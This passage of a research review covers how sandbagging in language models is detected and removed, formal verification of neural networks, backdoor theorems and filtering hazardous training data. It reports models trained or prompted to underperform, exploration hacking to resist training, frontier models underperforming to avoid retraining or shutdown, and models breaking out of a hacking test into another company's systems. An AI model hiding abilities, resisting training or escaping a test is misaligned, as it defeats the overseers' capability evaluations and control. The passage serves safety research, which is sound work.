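Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss can use a multiple-choice test. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score about as well as a guesser, so a score far below that suggests the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. With four options per question, a guesser would get ten or fewer of 100 questions right only about once in 7,000 tests.

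*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied the clinical test to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers. In a related experiment, two letters made up more than half the answers from one of them, Llama-3-8B. A model that always picks the same letters scores about as well as one that guesses, so the test misses it. The lopsided choice of letters is a clue to sandbagging, but only of this crude kind.

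*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could do better at detecting sandbagging. At AISI, a red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a blue team had to work out which. Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to imitate a much smaller model. One, Cedar, underperformed on many subjects, and the other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking problems. The red team also gave some of the models harmless oddities, such as switching languages mid-answer.

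The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and said it was confident that only Cedar, a sandbagger, was fit to deploy. One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had for comparison, with inert layers added to make it look bigger. The team put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95% because it expected a model of that size to do better. The rules may have encouraged such high estimates, since the team could win only by assigning each sandbagger a probability of at least 90%.

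The most useful evidence at this stage came from probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them.

In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on one correct answer from a test was enough to expose Cedar, but the team still got only two of the five right. It ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking problems. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 36 percentage points, although its password raised it by only 13. Some honest models also improved, one by ten points, so a higher score after training did not prove sandbagging.

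Sandbagging was therefore easier to remove than to detect. Removal is what matters for a negative capability claim, because the developer needs to know how well the model does after training, not why it did badly before. If the training also teaches the model something new, the score may overstate the model's original ability, which is the safer error. But the demonstrations had to come from the right task. Training on other tasks improved Cedar's hacking score but not Oak's, and training the models not to refuse requests helped neither. The main game had only two sandbaggers, and one demonstration was enough to restore each. That result supports a success rate of at least 22% at 95% confidence, and only for models of this kind.

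Noise injection takes fewer resources. Testers add small random changes to a model's weights, hoping to disrupt the sandbagging before they damage the ability. Taylor and colleagues found that it roughly doubled the scores of models prompted to sandbag. For Cedar and Oak, the best score with noise was on average only 9% higher than the original on tasks where they were sandbagging, and 4% higher on tasks where they weren't. Le and colleagues found that noise recovered at most 3% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models.

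### Recovering an ability without retraining

In 2026 several teams tried to restore hidden abilities by editing a model's internal activity while it ran. At each layer of a language model, a long list of numbers, h, represents the text so far. Le and colleagues recorded these numbers while a model was answering honestly and again while it was sandbagging. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. They then ran the sandbagging model and replaced its position along that direction with the honest value, t:

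h → h − (h·v)v + tv

They call this reference-grafting. A graft sets the position exactly, whereas steering adds the same amount whatever the current position. The difference matters because, with these locks, accuracy stayed low until the position was more than halfway to the honest value and then rose steeply. The table shows how much of the gap between the sandbagging score and the honest score the graft closed.

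| How the model came to sandbag | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| A prompt told it to answer wrongly | 24% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Password lock, multiple-choice questions | 94% to 101% |
| Password lock, code, models specialised in code | 92% to 105% |
| Password lock, code, a general model | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning, single-letter answers | 95% to 101% |
| Password lock with circuit breaking | −11% |

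Circuit breaking is extra training that, in this case, pushes the activity in many layers away from its normal values whenever the password is missing. An edit at one layer doesn't last, because later layers push the activity away again. On a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the graft seemed to close 89% of the gap when only the letter the model chose was counted. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%.

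The graft also needs examples of the model answering honestly, but two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging answers are enough. The pairs can come from a harmless subject. A direction found with school science questions restored hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. But a direction taken from a model that was sandbagging because of a prompt recovered almost nothing from a password-locked model. Most of these results used the password to obtain the honest examples, and an auditor facing a real sandbagger would not have the password. In one test without the password, recovery was about 28%.

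Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, explain why a graft works at some layers and not at others. In their account, early layers record that the model should answer badly, and a later layer reads that record and settles on an answer. A single graft works only at a layer ℓ in between:

last layer that writes the record ≤ ℓ ≤ first layer that settles the answer

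Before that window, later layers can write the record again, and after it the answer is already fixed. A graft at one layer worked in 28 of 33 runs on models that were sandbagging because of a prompt, a password lock or reinforcement learning, with a median recovery of 96%. It worked in none of the 15 runs on circuit-broken models, where the same layers do both jobs, so there is no window between the two.

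For those models Tan and colleagues used a "context graft". They saved the internal data that the model computes from the password and uses when processing later words, then inserted it while the model ran without the password. This restored the full ability in every password-locked and circuit-broken model they tried. They also proved that it must, because the model then performs the same computation as if someone had typed the password. The method is therefore of little use to an auditor who doesn't know the password. Data from a wrong password of a similar form also worked, but by the same proof this is equivalent to typing the wrong password, so the result mainly shows that these locks accepted many passwords.

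*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Heads that normally vary together in activity did so less when a model was sandbagging. In four models instructed to sandbag, switching off the heads that changed most recovered some of the ability. Doing the same when those models were answering honestly lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

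Their strongest method also trains a small number of new parameters in those heads on correct answers. It raised Llama-3.3-70B from 16.5% to 76.8% on a general knowledge test that the model was told to fail. On two password-locked models it reached about 52%, far above ordinary training in the same experiment. But putting five worked examples in the prompt was enough to reach 58% on one and 51% on the other, so these locks were not hard to open. On one circuit-broken model the method reached 57%, slightly below ordinary training, and on another it reached 39%, slightly above ordinary training.

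### The argument that training removes sandbagging

Training on the dangerous task is still the best-supported remedy. According to Redwood Research, it works only if the model also sandbags during training, the training penalises the sandbagging, and the penalty then removes it.

A model might sandbag in testing but not in training. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the rest. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that training won't include that task. Developers sometimes deliberately train and test on different tasks, because training directly on the test tasks could teach the ability instead of revealing it. A model might also detect that someone else wrote the demonstrations, imitate them well, and go back to failing when it writes its own answers. Redwood Research suggests mixing human and model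 text irregularly so that the model can't distinguish them.

If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its results may look odd next to its other scores, but if it sandbags on many, ordinary training is likely to remove the habit. The auditing game partly supports this. Training on almost any task exposed Cedar. Oak's sandbagging withstood training on other tasks, but its hacking results drew suspicion even before the blue team could train it. Odd results are a weak clue, however, since the blue team was more suspicious of Yew than of either sandbagger.

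The training penalises sandbagging only if people can supply good work or recognise it, and they are unlikely to manage either when models far exceed human skill. When models are only somewhat better than people, extra time helps, because a person can spend a week preparing or checking something that a model does in five minutes.

Even a clear penalty for sandbagging may not stop it. If a model sandbags on one training task in a thousand, correcting it barely changes the average score, so training puts little pressure on the model to change. Training may also be unable to draw out some abilities, such as a skill that a model picks up over a month of use. On the other hand, "do not sandbag" is a simple lesson, so a few examples should teach it, just as a few examples are enough to stop a model refusing requests. The experiments with single demonstrations support this.

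Reinforcement learning has a weakness of its own, because the model produces the attempts it learns from. One common method has the model attempt a problem several times and reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average reward. If every attempt fails equally badly, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A model could therefore hide an ability by never trying the strategies that would succeed, which researchers call exploration hacking.

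Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that a model can hide an ability from its testers. They trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to write faulty code when it saw signs of a safety test. Its code passed about 20% of checks when those signs were present, compared with 65% when they were absent. Reinforcement learning restored the ability if the initial training to underperform had been short, but not if it had been long. In a similar experiment with biology questions, the researchers rewarded accuracy, but the model became less accurate under test conditions while it kept improving in other contexts.

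Training on demonstrations quickly overcame this resistance, because a model that copies good answers doesn't have to find them. The biology model went from 80% to 98% after ten training steps. The coding models recovered within about 100 steps when trained on correct solutions from a smaller model. Training was also harder to resist on tasks that give partial credit, because some attempts score higher by chance and the training can build on them. Jang and colleagues used a single model family and one form of reinforcement learning, so a stronger method might have succeeded where theirs failed. Redwood Research adds that people can suggest a promising strategy to the model and check whether it follows the suggestion.

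Gradient hacking is a more speculative worry. Training adjusts each of a model's weights in whatever direction improves performance, on the assumption that the others stay fixed. In theory, a model could be arranged so that any small change to its goals would make it fail badly, so training would leave them unchanged. Redwood Research doubts that this would work and says the model would need advanced knowledge of its own workings. Adding noise or training only part of the model might also disrupt gradient hacking.

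Training doesn't have to work every time to be useful. In the earlier example, a dangerous model had a 10% chance of failing on purpose, so no run of failures could cut the odds of danger more than tenfold. If training removes sandbagging in 90% of such cases, the chance falls to 1% and the limit rises to a hundredfold. The 90% figure is hard to justify, because the evidence for it would have to come from models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

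### Sandbagging that nobody trained

Almost all the evidence comes from models that researchers made to sandbag. This is realistic for one risk, because a dishonest developer could also make a model sandbag. The developer could train it to fail official tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or use a backdoor that testers have no practical way to detect. A model might also learn to sandbag by accident. Taylor and colleagues warn that a failed attempt to remove a dangerous ability may only suppress it.

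A model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own goals might be easier or harder to catch than Cedar. Cedar had learned in training when and how to underperform, so it didn't need to reason about it. A model without that training might have to work out a plan, which monitors could read in its written reasoning, as they could with Jang and colleagues' models. But it might also adapt when testers tried to draw the ability out, which a password lock can't do.

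Recovery can also succeed for the wrong reason. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* found that training restored performance in models instructed to sandbag because it stopped them following instructions in general, not because it made them averse to sandbagging. A model that was sandbagging without instructions might not respond in the same way. Redwood Research thinks that success on several very different kinds of artificial sandbagger would largely answer this worry. So far, demonstrations work on most kinds, but Le and colleagues found that even training recovered less than a fifth of the hidden ability in their circuit-broken models.

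Some studies have tested models that nobody trained to sandbag. Niyigaba and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which frontier models in contrived situations underperformed without being told to. Jang and colleagues tested several frontier models on questions about hazardous biology, telling them that a high score would lead to retraining or shutdown. With little else in the prompt, the models mostly answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid spreading dangerous information. They rarely underperformed to influence their own training. When the prompt also explained why and how to underperform, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45.

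Wrong answers that a model gives to avoid harm also matter for a negative capability claim, because they lower the score as much as selfishly motivated ones would. They are probably easier to deal with, since a model that answers wrongly for this reason is likely to do so on many dangerous questions. A developer can include some of those questions in training and remove the habit before the test.

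In a more realistic version, twelve frontier models could learn about their training only by reading files in their working environment. Even with the least informative files, another model judging the transcripts classified 17.9% of the runs as exploration hacking. This rose only to 23.3% when the files also explained why and how to underperform. Rates varied widely between models, and many reasoned about their situation without acting on it. Jang and colleagues conclude that frontier models can already plan this kind of behaviour but are not consistently inclined to carry it out. Occasional attempts would probably fail, since exploration hacking has to continue throughout training to work. But a single deliberate failure on a short test could mislead a developer. Stronger models have also since replaced the ones they named.

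In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to get a higher score, according to an analysis that Tan and colleagues cite. The models were not holding back in that test, but they might hold back in one where a high score had a downside.

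## What can be proved mathematically about a trained model?

Testing always leaves some inputs untried, but a mathematical proof can cover every input. Formal verification uses such proofs to check programs. It needs a specification, which states exactly what the system must or must not do, and a mathematical model of the system. The proof shows that the model of the system meets the specification for every permitted input.

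Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim about a neural network as

for all x in X: ψ(f(x))

Here f is the function the network computes, X is the set of permitted inputs and ψ is the property its output must have. The claim has the same form as a negative capability claim, which begins "for every method m in E". A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lacks ψ. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

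### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and a single output:

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

The function relu, common in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.

Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, works out the range of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its relu lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the other term, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The true maximum is 1 because the two terms depend on the same inputs and can't both be positive, but interval bound propagation ignores that dependence.

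Splitting the problem into two cases proves that y is at most 1. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first term is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

A straight-line bound makes the split unnecessary. When z is between −1 and 1, relu(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cancels the inputs and leaves exactly 1. A method called CROWN applies this approach to whole networks by expressing its bounds as straight-line functions of the original inputs, so it keeps track of which quantities depend on each other.

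### Why proofs get harder as networks grow

Interval bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from the slack left by the one before. If every layer doubled the slack, as in the example, thirty layers would make the final bound about a billion times too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw the effect when they replaced CROWN's bounds with interval bounds in parts of some networks to save memory. The output bounds moved by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by 750 or more in a six-layer one, both 256 neurons wide. The bounds were still correct, but too loose to be of much use.

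Splitting can produce too many cases to check. Each relu whose input could be positive or negative may need two cases, so 20 of them can produce about a million combinations, and 300 can produce more than 10^90. Verifiers avoid most of these with branch and bound, which splits one relu at a time, recomputes the bounds, and drops any branch where the bounds already prove the property. The worst cases still take exponential time. Checking a relu network is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of difficult search problems.

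### What verifiers could prove by 2026

Researchers compare verifiers at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 contest had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The following year there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results show how much depends on the type of problem:

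| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 of 18 proved |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | A generated car appears at the requested distance | 8 proved, 12 refuted, 1 open |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 of 200 proved |
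| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | Rewordings don't alter the label | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The controller keeps the drone stable | 68 proved, 12 refuted |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The image generators are large, but only five numbers vary. The transformers, though tiny, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than ReLU.

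A rival tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark's designers had removed the properties for which they could find counterexamples. They warn that the remaining ones may not expose a verifier that claims to prove false properties. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the main track, and even α,β-CROWN gave one, so trusting a reported proof requires trusting the verifier's code. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

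The network in the proof also differs slightly from the one that runs, because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while computers round. An output very close to the limit can land on either side of it depending on how the computer rounds, so Ladner and colleagues had to fix the software version and set a tolerance for judging counterexamples.

Most of the image results are about local robustness, meaning that a classifier keeps its answer when an image changes slightly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove this robustness. One benchmark used networks trained to make such proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one of these networks classified 83.5% of the images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network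 trained for changes of up to 8 steps classified 57% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35% for changes of that size. Across six such networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN could neither prove nor disprove 5% of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each.

### How far language models are from this

Llama-3.3-70B, the model in the sandbagging game at AISI, has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition. Memory is one problem, because verifiers usually have to fit the weights and their own working data on a single graphics processor. Engineering can help with this. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved the peak memory for one wide network by splitting the work between two processors. Loose bounds and the number of cases are harder to fix. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make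 verification possible.

A robustness proof covers a small region around one photograph, but a proof that a language model cannot do something would have to cover every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Language models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so one prompt can lead to a huge number of answers.

For single prompts, Nazeri and colleagues proved only lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer. They treat the possible answers as a branching tree and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. A useful upper bound would require showing that nearly all the rest of the tree is harmless. That is far too much to search, so their upper bounds are statistical.

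"Certification" sometimes means an estimate, which can be valuable but isn't a proof about every input. For example, *Lumos* (2025) introduces a language for writing specifications of language model systems, where certifying a system means estimating how often its outputs are as desired over a chosen set of inputs.

Even a complete proof about one set of weights would not cover every method an attacker might use. If E includes further training, the attacker can change the weights, and the proof does not apply to the resulting network. A developer could try to prove the property for all weights within some distance of the originals, but this adds billions of variables to a problem that is already too large. A proof about fixed weights is most useful when the developer keeps them secure.

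### Nobody has a specification for "cannot help make a weapon"

Even if a verifier could handle any network, however large, the developer would still have to specify what property to prove. "The output never contains this exact sentence" is precise, but a model could satisfy it and still give the same instructions in other words.

A definition of "helping someone make a weapon" has to refer to things outside the model. Whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows, what equipment they have, and whether the method works. A paragraph on growing bacteria may be a school lesson for one person but give another the missing step in making a weapon. Answers that are individually harmless may be dangerous together.

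A developer could use a classifier to define harm and prove that the model never produces anything the classifier flags. Nazeri and colleagues' method already accepts either a classifier or a human moderator as the judge of harm. But any mistake the classifier makes would also be a mistake in the definition of harm. If the classifier misses a working recipe for something harmful because it is written in verse, a model could output that recipe and still meet the specification.

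The sentence classifiers in the competition have the same problem on a small scale. One has to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, turned them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the program that turns sentences into numbers. A counterexample inside the box also may not match any real sentence.

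Traditional verification takes the specification as given. *Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that for systems built on language models, we must first ask whether the specification and whoever judges against it deserve trust. Engineers can often write specifications for aircraft and power networks in terms of speeds, distances and voltages, but "dangerous help" has no comparable set of measurements.

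### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, rules out any single procedure that can take *any* program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. It can still be possible to prove that a particular program has the property. For example, anyone can prove that a one-line program that prints "hello" will never print anything else. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that nobody can prove an AI system safe, though people sometimes read it that way.

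*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies related reasoning to AI. It argues that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program P, one can build a new program that runs P in isolation, where it can do no harm, and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if P finishes, so a procedure that could always detect harm could also tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

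The argument is sound, but it concerns all possible programs. Alfonseca and colleagues reach their conclusion about superintelligence by assuming that such a system would include every program a universal computer can run. A developer has only one system to check and can refuse to deploy anything it fails to prove safe. This policy would reject some safe systems, but it is consistent with both theorems.

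For a fixed language model with limited prompt and answer lengths, the question is decidable in principle, because someone could list every prompt and every answer. The number of prompts makes this computationally infeasible in practice. An agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes is closer to the general programs in the theorem. Specifying a time limit, t, in the claim makes the problem finite again.

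A theorem about backdoors is more troubling for anyone who has to check another company's model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient test can detect it by querying the model. For certain simple training methods based on random features, even someone with the weights and the training data can't detect it. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, and "efficient" means the test finishes in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

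The result that covers every model is about testing from outside. The result about inspecting weights covers only particular training methods, which developers don't use for large language models. Neither shows that honest training produces undetectable backdoors by accident. A regulator who supervised the training, including the source of its random numbers, would also be in a better position than one who received only the finished model. But if the developer is dishonest, the first result seriously undermines any claim that a model lacks an ability, because the model could pass every practical test from outside and still have that ability hidden.

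Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that one common kind of backdoor can't be this secure. In this kind, the attacker's secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If the training can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule became easier to reconstruct as it became easier to install. When the rule was cryptographically hard, the attacker couldn't install it and the defender couldn't reconstruct it.

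However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor of a password-locked model would not have. Kaneko's result also does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights.

### Limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass

Some negative claims, such as that GPT-2 cannot process audio, follow from a model's architecture. Theorists have found less obvious limits in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before producing each token, however long the input is.

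*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve in one pass only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. Working out where each of five cups ends up after a list of swaps is outside TC⁰, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than another class, NC¹, as complexity theorists generally believe. If so, no transformer of this kind can solve the problem in one pass for lists of every length.

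These limits have little bearing on dangerous abilities. They concern arbitrarily long inputs, so a large enough transformer can still handle every list of up to, say, a hundred swaps. More importantly, language models don't have to answer in one pass. A model can write down where the cups are after each swap and continue from its notes, and Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that such notes greatly extend what transformers can compute. A model may also have memorised a dangerous recipe, in which case it has little to compute.

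*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes using automata theory and circuit complexity to predict what particular transformer designs can and can't do. The predictions most useful for safety may be about monitoring. If a task needs many steps in sequence, a model has to write some of them down, and someone may be able to read them.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

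A verifier has to do a great deal of calculation if it treats a network only as a set of numbers, but might need much less if it uses knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal activity, what algorithm it has learned.

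Researchers trained very small, one-layer transformers to find the largest number in a short list. Running such a model on every possible list would prove how often it is right, but for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that would take about 17 million runs. If the researchers understand the model's algorithm, they can instead group lists that the model handles in the same way and prove a bound on its accuracy for each group. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how they turn their explanation of the model into a program that takes the weights and returns a guaranteed bound on performance. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it will then be weak.

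Gross and colleagues found that more understanding allowed shorter proofs, and that a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound. The main obstacle they identified to using the method on larger models is that an explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights, so the proof has to assume that whatever is left over has the worst possible effect. These worst cases build up from one part of the network to the next, much as the slack in interval bounds does. Their networks also lacked some standard components of a language model.

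These proofs set lower limits on accuracy at a harmless task, but a negative capability claim needs an upper limit on success at a dangerous one. The same approach could in principle prove such a limit, but only if someone can write a formal rule for scoring the dangerous task.

### Estimating rare outputs without sampling

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what usually happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has made this its main research programme. In the toy network, if x₁ and x₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that y exceeds t is (1 − t)², which is one in a million for t = 0.999. A tester would need about a million samples to expect to see this happen once, while the formula gives the probability without any sampling.

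In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the chance that a small transformer's top choice for the next token would be a particular unlikely one. They compared searching for inputs that trigger the token with extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and the search methods usually had smaller errors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* examines how each approach fails at probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The searches often find no triggering input and return an estimate of zero. The earlier extrapolation method wrongly treats parts of the internal activity as independent and tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, though for a safety claim this is better than underestimating it.

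Hilton said in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, that the team had since moved to simpler networks to develop the theory. Its guiding conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is that a method that works from the network's structure should be able to estimate anything sampling can, at least as well.

The latest result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a plain network in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates the average, spread and correlations of the activity at each layer in turn, without running any inputs through the network as sampling does. It can use more detailed statistics if it needs more accuracy. The paper proves that, for wide enough networks with certain activation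 functions, the method reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes more than 100 times as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing. Its advantage was larger when it estimated the probability of rarer events.

These networks had random weights, but a model gets its abilities from training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that estimates for trained networks will need a description of the structure that training has added, and that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. ARC would also like to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, but nobody has stated this goal as a precise mathematical conjecture.

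Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what it does on each input. If someone could scramble a model's weights like this, finding hidden behaviour by studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms.

Even a successful estimator would not give a proof. ARC's estimates rest on assumptions, for example that two quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason for them to be related, and a false assumption can make an estimate badly wrong. An estimate of one in a billion would still be far more useful to a safety case than a few thousand failed attempts, if someone had shown that the method was reliable on trained models. ARC's goal also requires a formal definition of catastrophe, and ARC has done little work on this so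 far.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think developers should aim to prove how AI systems affect the world, and design the systems to make this possible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety to a standard at least as strict as the one for critical infrastructure. Its approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

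This approach responds to the problem with "dangerous help" because the world model would contain the facts about people, equipment and chemistry. The guarantee then depends on that model being right.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can only be as good as the description of it. For many of the threats that worry people most, that description would have to include accurate measurements of the current state of the world and things like human biology, which nobody can model in enough detail. Dickson doubted that AI would remove these difficulties in time to help.

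Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, replied to several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that the programme doesn't promise certainty, since its guarantees are relative to a stated world model, can be probabilistic, and can allow for uncertainty about the model itself. She added that a world model can be incomplete, as long as its assumptions about what it leaves out are cautious.

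The reply works well for systems with a narrow job. Engineers already use simplified, cautious models of bridges and aircraft, and they could model the world of an AI system that controls a power network in a similar way. It works less well for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. A cautious model of what strangers might do with an answer about chemistry would rule out most chemistry answers, and a permissive model would leave out the dangerous uses. The programme is therefore more promising for building new, limited systems than for showing that an existing language model cannot help with a weapon.

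### What cheap proofs change

AI systems can now write difficult mathematical proofs, which used to be slow and expensive work for specialists. Nobody has to trust an AI that writes a proof in a formal language, because a small, well-understood program can check every step. AI has also already helped build verification tools. Two people at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude write the code for one, Vibecheck, over two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, scoring 2,279 points in the main track against the winner's 2,344, and gave no wrong answers.

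AI systems could make several of these approaches more practical by reducing the work a proof takes. They could reverse-engineer a network to find a compact proof, or find a bound that replaces millions of cases, as the straight lines replaced the split in the toy network. But they can't prove a false claim, and in the hardest cases even the shortest proof of a true one may be too long to write down.

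They also can't make up for a missing specification. AI systems can draft specifications as well as proofs, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that when plain-language rules were automatically translated into formal ones, the results usually had correct grammar but often had the wrong meaning. A proof checker can't catch this mistake, because the proof is valid even though the theorem is about something else. If a developer says it has proved that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon, a reviewer should start by reading the definition of "help". When proofs are easy to produce, experts have to spend most of their effort on that definition.

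## Can a dangerous ability be removed from a model?

Testers and verifiers assess a trained model without changing it. A developer can also try to make a negative capability claim true by removing a dangerous ability or by training a model that never acquires it. The developer could then explain why the model fails at a dangerous task, as well as report that it does.

### Refusing, suppressing and never learning

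A model may fail to explain how to grow a pathogen because it refuses, because later training has suppressed the knowledge, or because it never learned how. The test score can be the same in each case, but the amount of work an attacker has to do to get the answer differs.

A refusal is evidence that a model will not do something, but not that it cannot, since rewording the request or retraining the model a little can get around the refusal. If training has suppressed dangerous knowledge, ordinary prompts no longer bring it out, but the weights may still contain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cites an argument that safety training often adds only a "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model.

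If the model never learned the facts, retraining can't uncover them, so the attacker has to teach them. When the attacker is able to retrain the model, only this kind of ignorance supports a "cannot" claim, and only up to some amount of teaching.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant is to delete the relevant documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for knowledge related to biological weapons:

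1. They had a language model list telltale terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
2. A program searched the training data for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in.
3. In the stricter version of the filter, they deleted all the others. In a milder version, used only for the last stage of training, a small classifier read the flagged documents and they deleted those it judged hazardous.
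4. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left, using the same 550 billion tokens' worth of text as for an unfiltered model.
5. They tested what the models knew, trained them on the hazardous documents, and tested them again.

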